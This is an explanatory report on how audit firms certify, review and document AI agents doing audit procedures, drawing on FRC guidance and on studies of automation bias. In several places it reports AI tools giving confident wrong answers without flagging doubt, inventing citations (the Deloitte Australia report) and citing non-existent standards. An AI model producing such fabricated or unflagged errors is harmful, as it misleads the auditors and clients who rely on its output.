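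The UK audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), developed its guidance on generative and agentic AI with a working group that included eight audit firms. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* describes the aim as codifying good practice the regulator has seen. The guidance sets no minimum amount of review and leaves that to firms' professional judgement. But *AI-related risks in audit*, an article by two lawyers published by the accountancy body ACCA, advises firms to treat the guidance as a compliance priority because the FRC intends to build its future work on it.

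### Checking the result and checking the work in progress

A person reviews the output after the agents finish. The FRC expects the reviewer to assess whether the output is complete, accurate and consistent, with itself and with what the reviewer knows about the company. The reviewer may also form an independent view and compare it with the output, for example by listing the main risks in the accounts without relying on the AI tool's list.

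Knowledge of the client matters because some errors can't be seen in the output. If a senior knows that the manufacturer installed a new press in March, they would expect a large installation bill among the 180 payments in the search for unrecorded liabilities. If there is none, the list of payments may be incomplete, or the manufacturer may not have paid the installer yet. Someone who knew only the agents' overview would have no reason to ask about the missing bill.

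Oversight, which takes place while the agents are working, can stop an error before it spreads. A senior who checks the first 20 service periods could notice that the model has misread "Q1 maintenance" and have the prompt corrected before the agents process the other 160 payments. The finished work would still need review, because the orchestrator can introduce new errors when it combines the results.

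### What triggers a control point

Oversight happens at control points, whose triggers the system's designers choose in advance. The table applies the main triggers to the payments example.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate result is ready | The system stops after extracting the invoice fields so that a junior can compare some of them with the invoices | Mistakes in later steps, such as a wrong service period |
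| An agent proposes an action | The system asks for permission before writing to a supplier | Errors that do not lead to such an action |
| The system reaches a limit on time or activity | The system pauses after every 50 payments | Errors that are not visible in the results so far |
| The model reports uncertainty | An agent refers an invoice with no clear service period to an auditor | Wrong answers that the model gives without reporting any doubt |

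Referring uncertain cases to auditors lets them spend their time on the items that seem to need it, but this depends on the model detecting the uncertainty. A model that wrongly treats "Q1" as January to March produces a plausible answer and may not flag it as uncertain. The FRC warns that a tool can sound fluent and confident when it is wrong.

A firm can test this before release by giving the tool deliberately ambiguous cases and counting how many it refers, but the test can include only ambiguities the firm has thought of. The firm could also tell the model to refer cases at the slightest doubt, but if the agents referred 90 of the 180 payments, the audit team would have to do half the work itself.

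Random checks select conclusions regardless of how uncertain the model is, and they are much better at revealing a widespread fault than a rare one. In the example, the agents reported that the company had correctly recorded 168 of the 180 items. If four of those conclusions are wrong and an auditor checks 30 of the 168 at random, the auditor has about a 55% chance of selecting at least one of the four. If a bad prompt had made 40 conclusions wrong, the auditor would almost certainly select at least one.

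A person at a control point can also introduce errors. The FRC treats the person's decision as an input to the system, one that can make the output worse if the person does not understand the task or approves the agent's proposal too readily.

### Four ways to reduce the risk of a wrong output

The FRC distinguishes three risks to audit quality. A tool may produce a deficient output, the audit team may misuse a good output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when the tool and the team perform as intended. The FRC describes four ways to mitigate the risk of deficient outputs: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

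**System design** includes the schemas, tools and division of work described earlier. Designers also decide which tasks to leave out of the system. For example, if a model is poor at judging whether a client's explanation is believable, they can give that task to a person from the start.

In **certification**, a firm centrally tests and approves a tool before audit teams rely on it. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for expense vouching would not automatically cover the search for unrecorded liabilities. The firm evaluates the tool's prompts, information sources and structure, and tests its outputs on ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that target known weaknesses. The firm usually cannot inspect the data a supplier used to train the language model, so the output tests may matter more than they would for other software.

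Before fully certifying the tool, a firm may let a few audit teams try it. These teams often also perform the full conventional procedure. The firm may need to repeat the certification process later if it changes the model, auditors want to use the tool for something else, or errors appear.

**Staff education and governance** cover how people use the tool. The firm can set criteria for when the tool is suitable, train auditors to recognise its known faults, and require them to use tested prompts from a library. Tighter control usually reduces risk but makes the tool less versatile.

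Human review and oversight address the risk that remains after other mitigations, so firms can do less of them when those mitigations are strong. Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, made this point at an event held by DataSnipper, an audit software company. According to DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, he said that a firm whose teams review outputs very thoroughly "can probably tolerate a greater degree of errors" in testing, and vice versa.

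Suppose an agent reaches a wrong conclusion on 5% of payments and reviewers catch 80% of those errors. The conclusions on 1% of payments will still be wrong. An agent working without any review would leave the same number of errors if it were wrong on 1% of payments.

A firm that relies on review needs evidence that its reviewers catch 80% of errors. If it relies on certification instead, it would need to test the agent on about 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Those cases would have to resemble the client documents that the agent handles in the firm's audits.

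Certification also provides less assurance when auditors write their own prompts, because the central team cannot test those prompts in advance. The FRC suggests that more extensive review may be appropriate in such cases. This would affect KPMG's plan to let auditors build their own agents in Clara.

The FRC also allows a firm to tolerate more errors from a tool if the procedure still leaves audit risk lower than the alternative would. Agents that examined all 1,200 of the manufacturer's payments might miss a few unrecorded liabilities but still find more of them than a junior who tested 180 payments without error. The firm would have to be careful how much it claimed for the procedure, because the evidence on each payment might be less conclusive than the junior's.

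### How firms certified tools before agents arrived

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes certification at the six largest UK audit firms, based mainly on information they supplied in spring 2024. All six tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them across the firm, but some had no formal written policy. Their processes had several possible gaps:

- Only two firms listed a tool's limitations in their certification templates. Others put this information in training or guidance.
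- Some UK firms did no further testing of tools that their global networks had certified, although they typically contributed to the global tests.
- Some firms exempted tools that only a small number of audit teams used, and left those teams to assess the tools themselves.
- Firms generally relied on the person in charge of a tool to notice when a change required recertification. One firm required recertification at least every three years.

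At the time, the firms used generative AI for chatbots and similar help, not to perform audit procedures. They planned to change their processes, which they acknowledged might not cover the additional risks of AI. The review is therefore a baseline for judging later improvements and does not show how the firms certify agents now. An exemption for tools with few users would matter much more if audit teams could build their own agents.

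Smaller firms may have no central team to certify anything. In *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the accountancy body ICAEW, its head of data analytics and technology, Ian Pay, said the FRC's guidance had too little detail for firms that depend on outside suppliers. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, wanted more advice on what to ask those suppliers. McConnon has since acknowledged that the FRC focused the guidance too narrowly on people who develop tools, although most firms buy them. According to DataSnipper, a firm that buys a tool might compensate with more review.

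### Board minutes: the auditor still reads everything

The FRC describes two hypothetical examples that require very different amounts of human checking. In one, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help auditors assess risks. It divides the minutes into numbered sections, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across meetings and combines the results. The model is prompted to cite the section behind each statement and to include a matter if its relevance is unclear.

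The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and industries. It trains auditors to watch for faults found in testing and requires them to use prompts its specialists wrote and tested.

The auditor must still read the minutes and check that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm requires the auditor to look more closely at the cited sections if the summary conflicts with what they already knew or affects the risk assessment. An auditor who reads the minutes may notice a lawsuit that the model left out of the summary, which checking the citations alone would not reveal.

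The hypothetical firm considers whether a more complex system could be reliable enough for auditors to skip reading the minutes. It doubts that current models could be that consistently good, and decides that a simple tool with a full human check is more efficient. Because auditors still read the minutes, the firm can also accept more faults in the tool when it certifies it.

The tool may therefore save little reading time. Its main benefit is directing auditors to important passages and perhaps revealing a pattern they would have missed, such as the same customer's late payments being mentioned briefly at three separate meetings. The firm also warns auditors not to treat the summary as a full account of the company's year and skip other work on the company's risks.

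### Contract selection: nobody checks each score

The other example is the contract review tool, which scores sales contracts so that auditors can test the riskier ones. Some signs of risk are clear-cut, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit. For others, the model has to judge the wording, for example to decide whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually. Ordinary software then calculates a score for each contract, using weights that technical specialists helped to set.

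Auditors perform substantive tests on every contract above a chosen score. They can see which signs of risk the tool found and adapt the tests accordingly. By default, however, nobody checks whether each score is correct. The auditor answers any questions the tool refers and reviews whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company. For example, if all the manufacturer's complicated installation contracts received low scores, an auditor who knew the business should ask why.

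Lighter review is easier to justify here than for the minutes because people test the selected contracts afterwards, and the team may perform other procedures on revenue. The firm also relies heavily on certification. Since people do not routinely correct the scores, the FRC considers the tool's accuracy in tests a good guide to its accuracy in use. The test results are a good guide only if the test contracts resemble the client's.

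### How a score becomes assurance

The assurance from this procedure depends on how well the tool selects risky contracts and how thoroughly auditors test them. The selection depends on whether the chosen signs indicate risk, whether their weights are sensible, how accurately the model extracts and evaluates the wording, and where the firm sets the threshold. The FRC gives no formula for combining these factors, but invented figures can show how they interact.

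Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 sales contracts, of which 100 carry a higher risk of misstated revenue. For simplicity, assume that all the misstatements are spread evenly among those 100 contracts, and that the auditor's tests find 90% of the misstatements in any contracts selected.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts selected for testing | 120 | 220 |
| Higher-risk contracts selected, out of 100 | 80 | 92 |
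| Higher-risk contracts left out | 20 | 8 |
| Share of all misstatements found | 72% | 83% |

The lower threshold requires 100 more tests to include 12 more higher-risk contracts. With the higher threshold, even perfect tests of the 120 selected contracts would find no more than 80% of the misstatements.

The earlier example of the audit risk formula allowed a detection risk of at most 12.5%. With the higher threshold, the contract procedure misses 28% of misstatements, so other procedures would have to find at least 55% of the missed ones to bring detection risk down to 12.5%, if they work independently of it. With the lower threshold, the contract procedure misses about 17%, and the others would need to find only about 27% of the missed ones.

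These calculations are only as accurate as the estimate of how many risky contracts the tool selects. If the tool selects 60 of the 100 instead of the estimated 80, the procedure finds 54% of the misstatements, while the firm believes it finds 72%. The FRC identifies this kind of overestimate as the main reason the firm's method might not comply with auditing standards.

### What happens to contracts with wrongly low scores?

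A risky contract that scores below the threshold normally receives no substantive test under this procedure. The tool selects contracts for their risk, so they do not represent the rest, and the auditor cannot simply project their test results onto the contracts left out.

The FRC does not consider the low-scoring contracts safe to ignore. Auditors testing the other contracts have to watch for signs of a systemic fault in the tool. Suppose a contract selected for its length also has "service credits", which reduce the customer's bill if a machine breaks down. If the tool did not recognise these as variable payments, the auditor could search all 1,000 contracts for the same term.

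The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives another example, in which a tool looks for unusual journal entries that might be fraudulent. It selects some entries because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of posting. The auditors find that these amounts are correct, so they ask whether the other entries with that description might be the odd ones. The other entries turn out to be genuine transactions that the company described wrongly. The auditors find this error only because they investigate why the tool selected the first entries.

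Both discoveries depend on a clue in the items the tool selected. If service credits appeared only in low-scoring contracts, auditors might never see them. A random sample of the low-scoring contracts would check the tool more directly, but the FRC's example does not include one. As Clark told ICAEW, auditors who use AI to check contracts cannot assume the checking is done.

Another set of draft advice, from a group of UK and Irish accountancy bodies called the CCAB, might require more checking. The CCAB opened a consultation on the ethical use of AI in June 2026, and according to ACCA, the draft's practical tips include validating all inputs and outputs. The FRC's example would fall short if each contract's score counts as an output, but it would comply if accountants only had to validate the tool's overall result.

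### How this compares with the review that firms describe

The firms' public statements are much less detailed than these hypothetical examples. KPMG, EY and Deloitte say people check their agents' output, but do not specify which source documents the reviewer must open. For example, CPA Practice Advisor's description of Deloitte's Omnia mentions only that professionals review the agents' preliminary conclusions.

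A reviewer who opens every document behind Omnia's conclusions would do roughly what the auditor does with the board minutes. Checking only whether the conclusions fit the client would be closer to the contract review, but in that review people test the contracts that the tool selects. If nobody tests the items on which Omnia's agents have drafted conclusions, the firm loses one of the main reasons for accepting a lighter review.

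In Project Exponential, KPMG kept human oversight through periodic checks and a final review. Cath Burnet, the firm's head of audit, said that human involvement had remained "critical", according to The Irish Times. KPMG has not said what triggered the periodic checks or whether staff chose items at random. The amount of review may change if KPMG sells such audits.

The amount of review may also fall as the tools improve. According to DataSnipper, McConnon said that within a few years it could look very different from what firms now expect.

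### What goes on the audit file

Anyone who checks an agent's work afterwards depends on the records the team and the firm have kept. In its 2025 guidance, the FRC divides these records between the audit file and the firm's central documentation. The guidance is not prescriptive, and inspectors still assess firms against the standards themselves. The table lists the main records for tools that perform audit procedures.

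| On the audit file | Held centrally |
|---|---|
| What the tool does and why the team used it | Why and how the firm developed or obtained the tool |
| The version of the tool and model, unless software already blocks unapproved versions | The history of approved and retired versions |
| The team's settings, prompts and input data | The source of data used for training or testing, and why the firm may use it |
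| How the team ensured that the input data were complete and accurate | Certification steps and tests |
| Why the audit met the criteria for using the tool | The criteria themselves, and the training and guidance for auditors |
| How the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan more work | How the firm made the tool's behaviour understandable enough for its purpose |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the tool's documentation it can keep centrally. If a team builds an agent for one audit, the FRC expects more of the record to be on that audit's file. A firm that buys a tool may be unable to obtain its full development history, and may rely partly on an independent report that the tool works as intended.

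Teams may not need to mention some tools on the audit file. The FRC's examples are chatbots that answer questions about a firm's methods and tools that write first drafts of working papers. Teams need to document a tool's use if an experienced auditor would need the information to understand the basis for the audit report or the significant matters that arose. An agent that only improves the wording of a junior's working paper might not need documentation, but one that carries out the junior's procedure normally would.

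### Reconstructing what an agent did

Suppose a senior wants to know why the agents reported the £26,500 press repair as unrecorded. If the invoice and the agents' intermediate results do not explain it, the senior would need the prompt and the model version. These could also help show whether the same fault affected other payments.

Running the agents again may not answer the question. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna, an audit data analytics director at the accounting firm RSM UK, told ICAEW that generative AI is "probabilistic by nature", so a second run could produce a different result. The supplier might also have withdrawn the model. A firm therefore has to keep the important intermediate results from the original run.

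When a team runs a tool several times, the FRC lets it judge whether to document every run or only the last. Recording only the last run makes sense if the earlier ones stopped because of a missing file. It would be misleading if an auditor had kept changing the prompt until the agents reported fewer problems.

The FRC suggests that a tool's output could include the reasoning behind it and references to the information the tool considered. Its earlier guidance accepts explanations that are approximate or produced afterwards. Such an explanation can help a reviewer understand a conclusion, but it does not replace a record of which documents the agent opened.

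KPMG's system in Project Exponential kept such a record. Burnet said it gave "full visibility and full traceability" of the agents' work, The Irish Times reported. A detailed log could show that an agent read the date 9 April on the haulage invoice. But if the agent had never asked for a delivery note, the log would not contain one, and the reviewer would have to know that it was missing.

A full reconstruction also has to include what people did. If an auditor allowed the agents to accept a purchase order in place of a missing invoice, a later reviewer would want to know who made that decision and what information they had seen. The FRC's lists of what to document do not specifically mention decisions at control points, but an experienced auditor might need a record of them to understand the test.

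FRC inspectors have so far seen few audit files where AI performed the procedures. According to DataSnipper, inspections run about a year behind, and firms first used generative AI mostly for productivity tasks. The FRC planned to review the use of generative AI at the eight largest UK firms later in 2026 and share its findings with the rest of the market.

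## Can human reviewers catch what agents get wrong?

A firm that relies on human review needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. None of the Big Four gives that figure in its launch announcements, and most experiments on people checking AI output were done outside auditing. The results of these experiments suggest that reviewers catch most simple misreadings but miss many errors that take specialist knowledge to recognise.

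### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a senior opens the finished search for unrecorded liabilities and picks a £14,600 payment to an engineering firm. The agents concluded "April service, no accrual required".

The senior needs to know enough to recognize a wrong answer. The FRC expects reviewers to have the expertise to identify faults in a tool's output, which for some uses means bringing in a specialist. Accounting knowledge is probably enough for this payment, but it would help to know that the engineering firm usually bills a month late.

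The senior also needs access to the invoice, because if an agent misread the service date, the rest of its conclusion may still follow logically from the wrong date. If opening and reading the invoice and searching the accruals takes ten minutes per payment, checking all 180 would take 30 hours.

Forming an independent view is harder. A senior who reads the agents' answer, "April service", before the invoice may look for April on the invoice and check nothing else. They could avoid this by working out the service period from the invoice first, but that means repeating part of the test.

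Reviewers must also have the authority to reject the work. Practitioners interviewed for ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* warned that an approval button does not give a person real control. Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, said that employees facing a long queue of cases with little explanation will "just click through". An audit deadline can have the same effect, because a senior who rejects the agents' work the day before the opinion is due may have no time to replace it.

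### Automation bias, polished output and volume

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in settings such as aviation found that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. A senior might never ask about a missing installation bill because the agents raised no concern, or might accept the agents' "April service" although the invoice shows 24 March. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

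Polished output makes errors even harder to catch. India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority, warns that auditors may accept machine-generated results because they appear credible, according to Financial Express' *NFRA’s first tech guidance warns auditors of AI risks*. ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* describes an experiment in which AI models quickly produced professional-looking reports on the risks in a fictional company's accounts. One report failed to identify a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff as possible signs of weak controls, and it treated a long relationship with the auditor as a sign of lower risk.

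Less experienced staff may be more easily misled by AI. The accounting firm PKF Antares reports in *Where AI Fits in the Audit Lifecycle* that its teams have seen AI confidently cite accounting standards that do not exist and give answers that are correct, but under the wrong set of accounting rules. A junior who doesn't know which rules apply would find the second kind of error hard to notice.

Volume also makes review difficult, because a reviewer of a fairly accurate system sees mostly correct work. If nine of the 180 conclusions are wrong, the senior reads 19 correct ones for every error. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that people who approve 99% of an AI system's proposals are probably a "rubber stamp".

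That rule of thumb can mislead, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 99% of the conclusions from an agent that was right 99% of the time. To check whether a high approval rate reflects a good agent or an inattentive reviewer, a firm could plant known errors among the real conclusions and count how many the reviewer reports. It would have to remove the planted errors before anyone relied on the work.

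### Nine errors among 180 payments

Nine wrong conclusions is about what the earlier calculation produced with 99% accuracy at each step, if every error spoils a conclusion. For simplicity, treat all 180 payments as having finished conclusions, including the four that the agents referred to an auditor. If the senior checks 25 payments chosen at random, the chance that none of the nine is among them is:

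(155/180) × (154/179) × … × (147/172) ≈ 0.25

The first fraction is the chance that one particular error falls among the 155 payments the senior does not check. The second is the chance that the next error does too, and so on for all nine.

The senior may also fail to recognise a wrong conclusion they review. If they recognise 70% of the errors they see, the chance of catching none rises to about 40%. On average, the sample contains 1.25 errors and the senior catches 0.9, leaving about eight in the file. A random sample of this size is therefore mainly useful as a warning, and a senior who finds one error should look for others like it.

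The table compares this sample with four alternatives, still assuming that the senior spends ten minutes on each payment and recognizes 70% of the errors in the payments checked. In the risk-based version, the senior identifies 40 payments that look more likely to be wrong, such as those with vague invoice descriptions. These 40 payments contain six of the nine errors, and the senior checks 25 of those 40 payments. In the rule-based version, a program flags 15 payments that contain four of the errors, and the senior checks those 15 and ten others chosen at random.

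| Method | Payments checked | Reviewer's time | Errors caught, on average | Chance of catching none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 25 | About 4 hours | 0.9 | 40% |
| Larger random sample | 72 | 12 hours | 2.5 | 5% |
| Risk-based selection | 25 | About 4 hours | 2.6 | 3% |
| Rule-based flags plus random sample | 25 | About 4 hours | 3.0 | Under 1% |
| Full review | 180 | 30 hours | 6.3 | Almost zero |

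Risk-based selection catches about as many errors as the larger random sample in a third of the time, but only if the senior has guessed correctly where the errors are. If the 40 payments contained only two of the nine errors, checking 25 of them would catch no more than the ordinary random sample. This could happen if the agents made mistakes on invoices that looked clear. In practice the senior would also check the largest payments, because the team cares about the total misstatement as well as the number of errors.

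A rule-based check costs almost nothing to run on all 180 payments. A program could flag, for example, every conclusion in which the service period ends after the invoice date. Somebody has to write and test these rules, but the firm can reuse them in many audits. The senior in the example also checks ten other payments in case there are errors that the rules do not cover.

Even a full review misses an average of 2.7 errors, and it takes 30 hours, which could use up much of the time the agents saved. The senior may also become less attentive while checking 180 payments. If they recognized only 50% of the errors, a full review would catch an average of 4.5.

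These figures assume that the senior recognises each error independently. Suppose instead that all nine errors come from the same misreading of "Q1 maintenance". A senior who knows the manufacturer's financial quarters would catch every one they saw, while one who doesn't would catch none, even after reading all 180 invoices. When errors share a cause, the reviewer's knowledge can matter more than the size of the sample. The FRC suggests that a firm may want to control a tool's use more tightly if reviewers cannot reliably identify its faults.

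### How often do people catch errors in AI output?

The 70% recognition rate is an assumption. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured such rates in *Bias in the Loop*, using a task that resembles part of an auditor's work. They showed 2,784 online participants in the US ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants decided whether it was correct. The researchers had created these figures themselves so they could control the errors.

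Participants caught 82% of simple digit errors and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for another year. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for which emissions to count. Misreading an invoice total is like the first kind of error, while assigning a repair to the wrong period can be like the last. If the senior in the payments example recognised only 31% of the errors they saw, they would have about a 67% chance of catching none of the nine when checking the random sample of 25.

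Participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures than the others, both wrong and correct ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An audit platform might discourage rejections in a similar way if reviewers can approve a conclusion with one click but must write an explanation to reject it. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though a larger reward might have. Participants with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

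The participants were not auditors. Every suggestion was also labeled as coming from AI, so the experiment cannot show how many of the errors people would have missed if they had thought a person made the suggestions.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested that difference with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise that had been marked 5 out of 10 but deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark, and listed which of the five answers were correct. The teachers then gave their own mark.

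When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.3 points, an increase of 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference. The closest audit equivalent of a generous mark is an agent that accepts a doubtful item, so the result does not show that auditors would approve such items because AI produced them. It does show that experts can leave much of an error uncorrected, whether they think a colleague or AI made it, even when they have the correct answers.

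Reviewers may do better if they form their own view before seeing the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before they saw AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (about 7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The rate after wrong advice must have been higher than 7%, because the 560 include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but when they did, it seemed to make their new estimates less accurate.

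Reviewers can also stop engaging with the text they approve. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) studied people who were testing AI systems for faults, not auditing accounts. When an AI tool could draft their reports, participants submitted 150 of 160 without edits. The median report was 52 words long, compared with 16 without the full set of AI support. One participant admitted to not having spent much time thinking about the content. Some of the drafts may have needed no changes, so the number of unedited reports doesn't show how many errors participants missed.

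Professionals may do better than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks suited to their field. Studies that found the bias with such experts and tasks had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the outcome and a reason to finish quickly. Auditors have a stake, since a missed error can damage their careers, but their time budgets also give them a reason to finish quickly.

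Training could help a little. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with AI help, and some received a warning that the AI could be wrong. Afterwards, 93% of those warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the rest. But noticing that a tool makes errors is easier than finding each one, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often it was wrong.

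### When auditors trust AI too little

Auditors can also reject good output. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with experienced auditors. The researchers recruited the auditors with the help of several major firms in the Netherlands and had them work in person, with pen and paper, according to *Study* (Moone, 2026), a report from the University of Illinois business school.

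The auditors had to evaluate a company's discount rate, which converts expected future income into a value today. Management had proposed a rate that favoured the company. A valuation specialist pointed this out in every version of the case, and the versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

Before the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skills, which often included data analytics and IT. They then rated the specialist who relied more on AI as less competent and gave that specialist's advice less weight. As a result, they were more willing to accept management's aggressive estimate. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this group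 did.

The researchers conclude that experienced auditors may dismiss AI-based advice because it threatens their view of their own expertise. Their article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much this would matter in an ordinary audit. The advice came from a human specialist rather than an agent. Because the advice was always sound, the experiments cannot show whether auditors who write about their strengths would also be more likely to accept bad advice.

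The same reaction could lead a manager to miss real liabilities in the payments example. The agents reported eight apparently unrecorded liabilities worth £212,000. A manager who thinks agents only produce false alarms might accept the client's first explanation for all eight.

Lack of knowledge can also lead reviewers to reject correct figures. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, one figure was correct, but participants needed to understand a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. The people who rejected this figure lacked the knowledge they needed, as did those who missed rule-based errors, and telling them to trust AI more or less would not have solved that problem.

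Auditors had similar difficulties with human specialists before firms adopted generative AI. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) cites research in which auditors sometimes failed to test the data and assumptions behind a specialist's estimate. It also cites researchers who contend that auditors often ignored specialists' work altogether.

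### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025, an AI-assisted report that Deloitte produced for the Australian government turned out to contain errors and invented citations. Prickett's *AI hallucinations in Deloitte Australia report highlight important role for compliance* calls the case a warning about trusting AI too much. The report was consulting work, so the case isn't evidence about the agents Deloitte uses in audits.

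It is still a useful example of failed review, because an invented reference, like the invented delivery note, is easy to catch. A reviewer can find that a source does not exist without knowing the subject, though they would need some knowledge of it to judge whether a real source supports the claim. Whatever checks Deloitte did, the false references were still in the report when the client received it.

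Many organisations check only part of what their AI tools produce. Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* cites a McKinsey survey in which 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees reviewed all of its content before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% or less. In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, about 81% of respondents were very or somewhat confident in the results from AI, but only 10.3% had the highest level of confidence in their own ability to spot errors. Neither survey is specific to audits, where the firm has to review the work before it signs the opinion.

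### Where will future reviewers learn?

The Irish Times notes that audit firms have traditionally billed clients for large teams of juniors who do labour-intensive work under a few senior staff. The work also trains the juniors. Someone who has vouched several hundred expenses has some idea of what an unusual invoice looks like. A few years later, they use that experience to review other people's work. If agents do the vouching, new seniors may have to review a procedure they have rarely performed.

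The effect would appear slowly because today's seniors learned before agents arrived. If the next generation recognised 50% of errors instead of 70%, the chance that a reviewer checking a random sample of 25 payments catches none of the nine errors would rise from about 40% to 52%. More of the agents' errors would reach the audit file even though the agents were no less accurate. The FRC mentions the erosion of human knowledge and expertise as a risk to firms, but excludes it from its guidance, which covers only the quality of audits that use AI.

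The profession usually replies that juniors will spend their time on more valuable work. A practitioner quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit and what it means for CPAs* says AI lets firms move auditors from repetitive tasks to areas that need judgement, critical thinking and scepticism. Seethamraju and Hecimovic, of the University of Sydney, studied how firms deal with deskilling, complacency and what the two researchers call an illusion of competence. They found that firms were prepared to manage these risks, partly by controlling how they deploy AI tools and by giving auditors more training early in their careers. Deloitte's tutor mode in Omnia is an example of this training. The study's qualitative methods can describe the firms' plans but cannot measure whether auditors trained this way become good reviewers.

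According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs*, a study of fraud risk assessment found that novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant risks than experienced auditors without it, and that experienced auditors with AI did best. But the novices who used AI may not have learned to notice when it misses a risk.

In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters have proposed two experiments that would come closer to answering the question. They predict that automating work with generative AI makes auditors less motivated by the work itself, and that this worsens their judgement in a later task. If they are right, handing juniors the difficult judgements after agents have done the routine work might not be enough.

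A firm could keep some routine work for training. In the payments example, a junior could test 25 randomly chosen payments without seeing the agents' conclusions, and investigate every difference with a senior. The junior would get practice, and the senior would get an independent view. Over many audits, the comparisons would also help the firm estimate how often its agents are wrong. Each search would take at least four hours of a junior's time, which a firm under pressure to cut fees might be reluctant to spend.

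### What audit committees think

A company's audit committee, a group of its directors, appoints and oversees the auditor. The Centre for Public Interest Audit, which does research and policy work for the large audit firms, reported in 2026 that 23% of audit committee chairs had "limited" confidence in AI. According to The Irish Times, their concerns included data security, hallucinations, and auditors relying too much on AI and becoming less sceptical.

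The newspaper's account does not give the number of chairs or what the other 77% answered, so the figure does not show that most chairs trust the technology. It also does not show that a quarter are unhappy with their auditors. ICAEW's *Trust in audit on the rise* (2025) reported that, in the centre's index for the previous year, every finance director, audit committee chair and equity investor surveyed was satisfied with auditors overall.

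American audit committee chairs have raised similar subjects. The PCAOB spoke to more than 250 of them in 2025, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. Accounting Today's *Audit committee chairs check in on AI* says that chairs talk to audit firms about the firms' AI tools. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, says a PCAOB paper on its conversations with chairs identifies the risks that automation makes auditors complacent and that new auditors struggle to learn how to challenge AI's answers.

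Chairs cannot easily judge these risks from a firm's assurance that people review everything its agents produce. They could learn more by asking what share of planted errors reviewers find, how long reviewers spend on each item, and whether they open the source documents.

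## Who is accountable under present rules when an agent performs a procedure?

When reviewers miss an agent's error, UK and US rules still hold the firm and the engagement partner responsible for it. An AI agent has no duties under either set of rules. Some practical questions remain open, including whose name belongs on a working paper an agent prepared and how many people have to look at it.

### The firm's duties under ISQM 1

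International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1) applies to the firm as a whole. It requires the firm to set objectives for the quality of its audits, identify what could prevent it from meeting them, design responses to those risks, and monitor whether the responses work. The firm must assign ultimate responsibility for this system to its chief executive, managing partner or board.

Agents fall under the requirements on resources. Both the technology a firm develops or buys and the way the firm uses it must be suitable for its audits. Certification is one way to meet this requirement. If an agent read British dates in the American order on several audits, the firm would have to find out why certification did not reveal the fault, how many audits it affected, and what to change.

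A national firm cannot pass this responsibility to the global network that built the agent. It can use the network's tests, but it must decide whether the agent suits its own audits or needs changes. For example, if a network had tested an agent only on American invoices, a UK firm would need evidence that the agent could handle VAT.

### The engagement partner's duties under ISA 220

Under ISA 220, which applies to individual audits, the engagement partner takes overall responsibility for the audit's quality and keeps that responsibility after assigning work to others. Before signing the opinion, the partner must review the audit file and talk with the team to be satisfied that the evidence supports the opinion. The partner must have been involved enough to judge the team's significant conclusions, but doesn't have to open every invoice.

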